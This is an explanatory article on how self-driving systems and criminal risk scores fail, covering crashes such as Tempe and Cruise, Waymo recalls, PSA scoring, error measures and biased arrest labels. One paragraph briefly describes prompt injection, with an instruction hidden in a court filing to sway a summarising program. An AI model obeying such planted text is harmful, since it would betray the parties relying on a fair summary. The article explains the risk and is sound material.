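# Algorithms that drive vehicles and advise judges: how they go wrong, how they can be misled, and how they can be corrected

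## What do algorithms decide on the road and in court?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into an output. Algorithms now take part in two kinds of decision that people once made unaided. On the road, software drives taxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company's vehicles have travelled well over 100 million miles without a human driver. In the criminal courts, software scores defendants on how likely they are to miss a hearing or face a new arrest. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of American jurisdictions give judges one such score, the Public Safety Assessment.

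Both fields use models, which are formulas or trained networks that turn facts about a street or a person into an estimate or an action. A model's output moves the car on the road, but in court it usually goes to a person. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, the British politician and part-time judge Robert Buckland distinguishes between software that does court administration, software that helps a judge decide, and software that would replace the judge. He finds that most current decision-making systems, if not all, only help the judge.

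### One driving decision

Suppose a driverless car is travelling down a city street at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects) record the scene, and software matches the readings to a stored map to locate the car. The perception stage then detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a pedestrian, and estimates her position and speed. The prediction stage forecasts where she and everyone else nearby will be over the next several seconds. The planning stage uses those forecasts to compute a safe path for the car, and the control stage converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle then repeats with fresh readings.

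*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this chain as the classical design and says it is practical because engineers can debug, improve or replace one stage without changing the others. The design is weak where one stage passes its results to the next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of newer designs, notes that engineers may tune perception for detection tests that have little bearing on planning, and that the prediction stage may produce forecasts the planner cannot use.

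Newer systems try to remove the problem by training the whole chain together, which engineers call end-to-end training. The network proposes a path, and the training procedure compares it with recorded driving and uses the difference to adjust every part of the network, including the part that recognises objects. A network trained this way may still have separate components. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla and the British company Wayve favour one large network, while Waymo trains three connected ones. If engineers know what each component should produce, they can test it separately, which helps them show that the system works. Such testing is much harder with a single network whose intermediate steps have no obvious meaning.

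Some designs also include a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text or actions. Waymo trained its own with the help of Google's Gemini. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane may be physically clear, but the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Such models can be slow, though, and they sometimes overlook objects or report ones that are not there. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 1.1 metres during each tenth of a second of delay. Waymo says it therefore runs a faster network, which fuses camera, lidar and radar data, beside the vision-language model. A third network uses the output of both to generate the car's path, and separate onboard software checks that path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this general kind of arrangement, with slow reasoning alongside fast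 control, a dual system.

### Driver assistance, automated driving and design limits

Many cars can steer and brake for themselves without being driverless in the sense used above. The usual terms come from SAE International, an engineering association that grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), builds on this scale in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 system can control steering and speed at once, but the human driver must stay fully engaged. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system can drive with nobody ready to take over, but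 only in certain circumstances, while a Level 5 system has no such limit.

Most of the engineering and legal argument is about what counts as "certain circumstances". Engineers call these the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. The draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. A snowy mountain pass may therefore be outside the domain of a car that performs well on dry urban streets. A crash there, unlike one inside the domain, would raise the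 question of why the system was driving at all.

Risk scores have roughly similar limits on their use. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) restricts the assessment to people who were arrested in the community and whose cases are pending. The assessment is not meant for prisoners charged over something they did in prison.

### One bail decision

After an arrest, someone has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what terms. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a risk assessment instrument for this moment, a formula that turns facts about a person into estimated risks. It has nine inputs. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, from the organisation Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, they are:

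- age at arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending
- any earlier misdemeanour conviction
- any earlier felony conviction
- any earlier violent conviction
- any missed court date in the past two years
- any older missed court date
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

Imai and colleagues group these as age plus eight criminal-history factors. In most places, staff look up the facts in local databases, as APPR's *Pretrial Readiness* explains. Software must then calculate the scores, because APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand.

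The sums are short. For example, a 22-year-old man arrested for shoplifting might have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date from last year, and have never served a sentence. *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the American criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL, lists the points for each factor, and the shoplifting itself adds none. His total for failure to appear in court is four, with one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date. His total for new criminal arrest is seven, with two points for being under 23, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed date. A man of 23 with the same record would get five. The 22-year-old's total for new violent arrest is two, with one point each for the pending charge and the conviction.

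The software converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, with 6 the highest risk, and turns the third into a violence flag that is either present or absent. The report to the judge must keep the three results separate and list every factor behind them.

Each jurisdiction writes its own framework to match scores to conditions of release. In an example from Fresno County's *Public Safety Assessment*, a defendant who scores 1 for missing court and 2 for new arrest falls under release on recognisance (a promise to return), while one who scores 5 and 6 falls under pretrial services. The framework for Davis County, published by Utah Courts, also provides for stricter conditions when the charge is violent. APPR's *Promoting Success* says that a framework should never recommend detention and that the final decision always rests with the judicial officer.

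Judges use that freedom to reject recommendations. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in four Utah counties, including Davis, where judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing or lawyers present. In 46.1% of all cases where the judge received the PSA, the framework recommended release without cash bail but the judge imposed it. The same figures imply that judges rejected about seven in ten of the recommendations for release without cash bail.

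*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) concludes that most scoring instruments in use around the world rest on older statistical methods, not machine learning. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating a probability from a weighted sum, and are rounded to whole numbers. COMPAS, a commercial score best known for the dispute over its fairness to Black defendants, also seems to behave much like a simple weighted sum, though its owner publishes little about it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working exception, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combined many decision trees. They reasonably suggest that the methods are simple because a handful of facts about age and record probably contains few of the intricate patterns that machine learning is good at finding in images or text.

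### How to measure a score's mistakes

In this example, a model sorts 100 defendants into three risk bands, and the court releases them all and tracks whom the police arrest again. The figures are invented but fairly typical of how well such scores perform.

| Band | Predicted risk | Defendants | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Medium | 30% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
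| High | 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The label here, meaning the recorded outcome that the model is meant to predict, is a new arrest. The base rate, the share of the group with that outcome, is 30%. To act on the bands, the court needs a cut-off above which a defendant counts as high risk. Suppose it flags only the high band. It then flags 8 of the 70 people with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 11%, and misses 18 of the 30 people with a new arrest, a false negative rate of 60%. Of the 20 people it flags, 12 have a new arrest, so the positive predictive value is also 60%.

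Now suppose the court also flags the medium band. With the same model, the false negative rate drops to 20%, but the false positive rate rises to 51% and the positive predictive value falls to 40%.

Two further measures do not depend on the cut-off. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It is perfect in the table, where the model gave the low band a 15% risk and 6 of the 40 people in that band (15%) had a new arrest. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random person with a new arrest above a random person without one, with ties counting as half. The table's AUC is 0.70, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. They add that very few validation studies report calibration,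 which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to read a score as a probability.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide because flagging nobody gives correct predictions for 70 of the 100 defendants, only four fewer than flagging the high band alone.

Lowering the cut-off from high to medium flags 12 more people who would be arrested again and 28 more who would not. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a new arrest represents and how much harm bail conditions or jail do to someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Statistics cannot settle this, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as normative. With the PSA, whoever writes the local framework makes that choice. Engineers face a similar choice when they set how likely it must be that a shape is a person before a car brakes hard, because needless braking can also hurt people.

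### Who acts, how fast, and what anyone can see afterwards

An automated driving system acts on its own within a fraction of a second, too fast for a supervisor to approve each movement of the wheel. A judge who receives a risk score has time to read it, compare it with the file and set it aside. Level 2 driver assistance is an awkward middle case, because a human is responsible but must react as quickly as traffic requires.

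Errors also leave different traces. A collision is easy to see, and according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, automated vehicles tend to have advanced data recording. Companies must report the most serious crashes to the regulator within five days. But many Level 2 cars record little, so the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

If a judge jails someone who would have gone home and stayed out of trouble, nothing happens that could reveal the mistake, because a person in jail cannot skip court or be arrested again on the street. When a judge releases someone, the outcome still does not show whether that person's score was wrong. Six people in the table's low band had a new arrest, which is exactly the number the model predicted. Researchers can detect errors in a score only across many cases, and even then they have to estimate what would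 have happened if the people in jail had been released.

Imai and colleagues object more fundamentally that ordinary risk scores predict what will happen if the court does nothing, but not whether bail would change the outcome. Cash bail may not help with a high-risk defendant, and may even make things worse. A driving planner, by contrast, has to account for the effects of the manoeuvre it selects, at least in principle.

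### How a model becomes distorted

The model in the table makes many mistakes, but only the ordinary ones that come with uncertain prediction. A model is distorted when its outputs depart systematically from what it is meant to measure or do. The examples below illustrate distortion, though real cases often combine several causes.

| Source of distortion | On the road | In court |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Engineers tune a network to pass detection tests that matter little for steering | A score predicts arrests, and officials treat it as predicting crimes |
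| Poor or old data | The training footage contains hardly any wheelchair users | A formula reflects the defendants of twenty years ago |
| Faulty code | A unit error puts a cyclist two metres from her true position | A programmer attaches the points for one factor to another |
| Changed setting | A city introduces a tram unlike any in the training data | A county adopts a score built on another region's defendants |
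| Manipulated input | Someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that the car misreads it | Someone plants a false entry in a criminal record |
| Misuse of the output | A driver with Level 2 assistance stops watching the road | A judge reads a score of 5 out of 6 as a five-in-six chance of arrest |

Data problems can reinforce themselves. Lo Piano (2020), in *Ethical principles in machine learning and artificial intelligence*, describes how heavier patrolling of a neighbourhood leads to more arrests there, which raise the residents' average risk score and so bring more patrols.

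Unlike the other causes of error, manipulation is deliberate. One form, the adversarial example, is an input altered by calculation to make a model err, though a person would read it correctly or notice nothing. Another, prompt injection, is text placed in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction instead of as material to be judged. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a court filing for a summarising program to favour one side. Prompt injection can't affect the PSA, because it takes in nine facts and no free text. To mislead it, someone would have to corrupt the records that staff consult.

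## Why do driving systems misjudge the road when nobody is attacking them?

A driving system can fail at any stage without outside interference. A sensor may miss an object, the perception software may mislabel it, or the prediction software may forecast the wrong path for it. The planner may also respond badly to a scene that the earlier stages interpreted correctly. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so a small early error can grow. Crash reports and recall filings sometimes contain enough detail to show where the failure began. The most detailed account concerns the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

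### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, which had been driving for about 19 minutes. An employee in the driver's seat was responsible for supervising it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted to km/h.

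| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
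| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane; system detects an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 63 | | Operator takes the wheel |

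The sensors worked. Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. Video from the forward cameras shows her only in the last two seconds or so, but radar and lidar do not depend on street lighting.

The software's first error was in classifying Herzberg. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", but it never labeled her a pedestrian. The NTSB links this to the lack of a crosswalk where she crossed, because the software's design did not account for jaywalkers.

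A wrong label might not have been fatal if the system had noticed that the object was moving across the road. The system predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and the typical goal of that type of object. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated Herzberg as a new object. A single position gives no speed or direction, so she appeared to be stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a little history to build up, the system assigned the goal that went with it, and vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane normally travel along the lane. A person on foot moves perhaps 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is little evidence against that assumption. The software therefore switched between two wrong predictions, that she would stand still and that she would travel along the lane.

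If the software had classified her as a pedestrian throughout, it might have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, even though it was not designed to account for people crossing between junctions.

By 1.5 seconds before impact she was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to pass to her right. Three-tenths of a second later it relabelled her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer round her. The system classed this as an emergency, which it defined as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or a change in braking force more abrupt than a set limit. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that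 second began.

By the end of that second, no braking within the system's limits could have prevented the collision. The design also ruled out braking hard just to soften an impact, so the system sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently.

The one-second delay probably contributed far less to the harm than the four seconds before it, when the system was tracking Herzberg and planned no response. On a rough calculation from the limits that NTSB gives, a car that began braking at once, 1.2 seconds before impact, would still have hit her at about 55 km/h instead of 63, because the software let braking force build up only gradually.

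### Why each design choice looked reasonable

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. In the preceding year and a half, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not attribute those collisions to needless braking, but they make Uber's concern understandable.

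Each of the other choices is also defensible on its own. The software had no basis for predicting where an unidentified object was heading, so it treated the object as stationary. Discarding the history of a relabelled object may have seemed prudent because the system had gathered that history under a label it had since rejected. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

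These choices were dangerous because they depended on one another. Prediction worked only if the label was stable, and the planner worked only if the prediction was right. The delay before braking was safe only if the operator was watching the road, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor.

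Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory systems switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which makes the result look better than it should. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before impact.

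Uber then rewrote the parts that had failed. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing between junctions, and braked hard even when that could only reduce the force of a crash. In Uber's simulation, it identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing its cars at no more than 40 km/h, well below the car's speed in the crash.

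### When a classification hides the system's doubt

The repeated relabelling in Tempe was a sign of uncertainty. A classifier typically computes a probability for each possible label and passes on the most probable label. Suppose it gives 40% to bicycle, 35% to vehicle and 25% to pedestrian. If the next stage receives only the word "bicycle", it will treat a 40% guess as a fact. Yet a one-in-four chance that a person is walking into the road would be reason enough to slow down. Uber's system had a similar weakness. Each new label replaced the last, and the software did not treat the disagreement between them as a reason for caution.

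Engineers can reduce the problem by passing several possible labels and paths to the planner, or by training the system end to end so that prediction can use more than a single label. But a planner that brakes whenever there is even a small chance of a pedestrian will again produce the false alarms that worried Uber.

### The Cruise crash: a sensible rule applied to the wrong collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then moved off with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres), as the programmer Dan Luu recounts in his notes on the investigation. She survived with serious injuries.

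Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found:

- The car failed to detect where the woman was.
- It misjudged which part of the car had hit her.
- It was wrong about its own position.

Together these errors led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop. The software had classified the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling over.

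Pulling over is good practice after a minor scrape, because a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause a second crash or block an ambulance, and a driverless car has nobody on board to move it. But it is only safe if the software has tracked where everyone involved in the collision has gone. A human driver who has just hit someone and can no longer see her has an obvious reason not to move. The Cruise car had lost track of the woman, but its software still made it pull over.

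In Tempe, the planner did too little because perception and prediction had failed. In San Francisco, the car was right to stop at first, and the worst error came afterwards, when the software moved the car again although it had time to wait. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed the same investigation and notes that the public version of Exponent's 86-page report is redacted. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check how the three errors combined.

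The sequence also explains why Cruise's dealings with regulators mattered so much. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the DMV said the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct, said the company had tried to play regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but they received only part of it because of internet connection problems (Electrek, 2024).

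The software made its most serious error in the missing seconds. A viewer who saw only the first part would have seen the car hit a woman whom another driver had thrown in front of it, and then stop, which looks like bad luck. Nobody could have asked for the error to be corrected without knowing about the missing seconds.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, so the company did not hide it from every regulator indefinitely. He adds that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The firm's conclusions about Cruise may be sound, but its account of who knew what is incomplete.

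Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that after the incident, Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and it laid off 24% of its staff that December.

### Waymo's flooded roads: seeing the hazard and driving into it

A system can also detect a hazard and still choose the wrong response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood washed it away, according to San Antonio Report.

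Waymo left the filing's field for the cause blank, so the cause has to be inferred. Cars often cross shallow water safely, and one that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would endanger the traffic behind it. Slowing down and continuing is therefore sensible on most wet roads, but it requires an estimate of depth, and cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface. The car's existing sensors were good enough to detect that something was wrong. The fault may have been in the depth estimate or in the threshold at which the planner decides to stop.

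On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain of its whole fleet, changing the cars' maps and adding weather controls to keep them away from fast roads at risk of flooding. Four days later, it decided to formally recall the software on all 3,791 of its vehicles that could drive without a person. The limits were a substitute for a permanent fix, which NHTSA (2026) recorded as still under development when it acknowledged the recall.

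The limits failed within weeks. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reported that another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May and got stuck. Waymo relies on National Weather Service alerts to prepare its cars for bad weather. According to CarScoops, Waymo told reporters that rain fell so fast that the car was stuck before any alert went out. Keeping cars away from flood-prone areas does not help a car that meets a flood elsewhere, because the software that decides whether to drive into the water is unchanged.

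Waymo stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio in late April. By 25 May it had suspended service in six American cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). This was a crude but effective remedy, because it kept the cars off flooded roads.

### Tesla in poor visibility and at red lights

Bad weather can also degrade the data from a car's sensors. This matters particularly for Tesla, whose driver-assistance software relies mainly on cameras. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is only a Level 2 system.

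In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation centred on whether the software could recognise when visibility was too poor and respond appropriately. If glare hides part of an image, failing to see a pedestrian there is weak evidence that the road is clear. A system that treats it as strong evidence makes the same kind of mistake as a planner that treats an uncertain label as fact.

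A year later the agency opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the software had driven through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. A car might run a red light because its cameras missed the light, because its perception software matched the car's lane to another lane's signal, or because its planner mishandled a light that the software had read correctly. A crash alone does not show which of these happened. The agency can also open an investigation without having found a defect.

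### One fault in thousands of cars

Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars make the same mistakes as one another, and the clearest example is their trouble with roadworks in 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on the same day, in which its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. Then, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where work was under way.

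Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first would be an error of perception and the second an error of planning, in which a car might have entered the closed lane to avoid something else.

Suppose 1,000 human drivers pass a closed lane and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. About ten will enter, scattered roughly at random. If 1,000 cars run the same software, their mistakes will be much less independent. On most nights they may all pass safely, but when a crew arranges its cones in a way the software misreads, many cars may enter the same lane within hours. The software's average error rate could even be lower than the human drivers', but its errors would cluster. Waymo's filing does not give the number of cars that passed the Bay Area site correctly, so the seven errors cannot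 be turned into a rate.

On a recall form, the manufacturer states what share of the recalled products has the defect. A factory fault in a mechanical part may affect only some of them. Waymo entered 100% for the 3,871 vehicles in the construction-zone recall.

The shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June and had reached every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. The last change is important because the car can slow down before it has confirmed that it is in a construction zone.

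It did not end the problem. In November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after more of its cars entered closed construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes three such events in Burlingame, near San Francisco. Another Waymo tried to drive round a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo halted freeway driving across the country and filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but a fix for them was still in development. NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier Waymo update worked as intended to stop its cars passing stopped school buses.

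### Why rare situations keep appearing

Engineers often attribute such failures to rare situations. A model learns by reducing its average error over a large set of driving examples, so a scene that appears once in a million examples has almost no effect on the average. The model can perform very well in training and still handle that scene badly.

A fleet drives so many miles that it can repeatedly encounter situations a single driver may never see. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 80 years to cover a million miles. Waymo's cars have driven more than 100 million miles, so they have probably encountered a once-in-a-million-miles situation about 100 times. When a company expands into new cities, its cars also encounter weather and road layouts that its earlier data may not contain.

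Not every failure involves a rare event. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death. The company's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them to expect this. Yet the engineers had left jaywalkers out of the software's predictions.

Driving systems often misjudge situations that combine common elements in an unusual way. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Hand signals from police and briefly blocked views are both common. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there and that the last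 signal still applied.

Engineers cannot list every such combination in advance, so they need a safe response for scenes that the software misinterprets, but no single response suits them all. The right response for the Cruise car with a woman underneath it was to stay still, and stopping before the water would have saved the Waymo in San Antonio. On an open freeway, though, a sudden stop can cause a crash.

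## How does a reoffending risk score become wrong?

A driving system's mistakes often show up within seconds, but a risk score can be wrong for years before anyone notices. The error may come from the outcome the score predicts, the people whose records supplied the data, the rarity of the crime, or a bug in the software that calculates the score.

### Arrests stand in for crimes

No court has a list of everyone who reoffended, so researchers who build or test a score usually use a new arrest or conviction as the label. Neither happens unless the police learn of a crime and act on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that many crimes go unreported, and that the gap between recorded and actual crime can vary with local law enforcement resources.

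Suppose two districts each contain 1,000 people with a criminal record, and in each district 400 of them commit one new offence within two years. Police in the first district make an arrest for 30% of offences. Police in the second district patrol more heavily and make an arrest for 60%. The records will show 120 people with a new arrest in the first district (12%) and 240 in the second (24%). A model trained on these records will rate people in the second district as twice as risky, although they offend at the same rate. Removing the district from the inputs may not help, because the model can pick up much of the same difference from income or the number of earlier arrests.

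An ordinary test would not expose the error because it uses the same label as the training. The model predicts 12% and 24%, the police then arrest 12% and 24%, and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

The distortion is smaller for people who offend often. If each of the 400 commits five offences, with an independent chance of arrest each time, about 83% of them in the first district and 99% in the second will be arrested at least once. The rearrest rates are then much closer, at 33% and 40%. An arrest label is most misleading for people who offend only once or twice. Using convictions instead would exclude arrests that didn't lead to one, but it would still miss crimes the police never solved, and the label would depend on prosecutors' choices as well as those of the police.

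Policing affects the inputs as well as the label. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives an invented example with ten risk markers of the kind found in official records, such as earlier arrests. Two groups commit violence at the same rate of 3%, but the second is more heavily policed. Among people who will not be violent, each marker is present for 15% of the first group and 35% of the second. The same cut-off then wrongly flags 1.1% of the non-violent people in the first group and 14.8% in the second. In the first group 64% of flags are correct, compared with 11% in the second.

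Those percentages follow from the example's assumptions and don't describe any real instrument. The example initially assumes that heavier policing adds nothing to the records of people who will be violent. When Pollanen partly relaxes that assumption, the gap narrows only slightly, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

Some outcomes depend much less on the police than rearrest does. A court records whether a defendant turned up, however heavily his neighbourhood is policed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi would therefore put more trust in studies that predict missed hearings or parole breaches than in studies that predict rearrest. This is a good reason to trust the failure-to-appear half of an instrument like the Public Safety Assessment more than its new-arrest half. Even so, a defendant with six hearings has more chances to miss one than a defendant with two, and the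 record may not show whether someone fled or missed a bus. Parole breaches seem less reliable than missed hearings, because an officer who tests someone for drugs every week will find more breaches than one who tests every month.

Courts also determine whose outcomes a model can learn from. A judge might see 100 defendants with identical records, jail 40 because they have made threats, which the data do not include, and release the other 60, of whom 12 are arrested again. The model would learn that this record carries a 20% risk. If half of the jailed defendants would also have been arrested again, the correct figure is 32%. Researchers call this the selective label problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a partial remedy for courts that assign cases to judges at random. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and those people's outcomes supply some of the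 missing data. Researchers still have to make assumptions about defendants whom every judge would jail.

### A Swedish formula in the Netherlands

Many jurisdictions adopt a score that researchers built elsewhere. The Dutch probation service did so in 2018 with OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, and the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) later examined its use in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. Researchers at the University of Oxford had fitted the formula to the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service used it for prisoners, but also for people serving sentences outside prison and for suspects who had not been convicted.

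A probation officer answers thirteen questions on topics such as age, earlier violence, work, income and drug use. OxRec then calculates the probability of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two years. A probability below 30% of any new offence within two years counts as low risk, 30% to 49% as medium, and 50% or more as high. The results go into the report that the prosecutor and the judge receive.

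Before the launch, the developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found that it greatly overestimated their risk. They recalibrated it by lowering everyone's prediction by the same factor until the average matched the observed rate. This corrects an overall difference between two countries, but it assumes that each fact about a person matters as much in one country as in the other.

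Suppose a formula from another country gives people with a job a 30% risk of reoffending and people without one a 50% risk, and the two groups are equally large. The average prediction is 40%. If the local reoffending rate is 30%, recalibration multiplies every prediction by three quarters, giving 22.5% and 37.5%. The average is now correct. But if having a job makes no difference to reoffending in the new country, everyone's risk is 30%, so the recalibrated predictions are too low for people with a job and too high for people without one.

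In the Dutch test of OxRec, the group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish group, but reoffended less. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. Eleven of the thirteen questions were also defined differently. For example, the Swedish data counted people as employed if they had paid work for at least four hours a month, while the Dutch data also counted volunteering and looking after one's children. The researchers acknowledged that these differences may have weakened the predictions.

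An AUC of 0.68 is ordinary for such instruments, as the range for American pretrial scores shows, and does not mean that OxRec was useless in the Netherlands. Its weakness was that its weights still came from the records of Swedish prisoners, which were 16 to 24 years old by 2025. Refitting the formula to Dutch data would have addressed this directly. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid points out that the probation service could have used the test data or the records it had collected since 2018 to do this, but used neither.

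Three other instruments, which Dutch probation officers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, have even less local evidence to support them. The best known, Static-99R, is based mostly on North American data from 1957 to 2007. Researchers tested it on Dutch offenders from 1995 to 2002 and found an AUC of 0.74, but did not check its calibration. The other two, Stable-2007 and Acute-2007, may work well, but the probation service had no Dutch validation of either.

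The problem extends beyond one country. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing research is not enough to establish with confidence which instruments predict best, or how any of them would perform outside the place where it was tested. In one review they cite, the AUC of sentencing instruments ranged from 0.57, only slightly better than guessing, to 0.75, even among studies of more than 500 people.

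### Why most flags for serious violence are wrong

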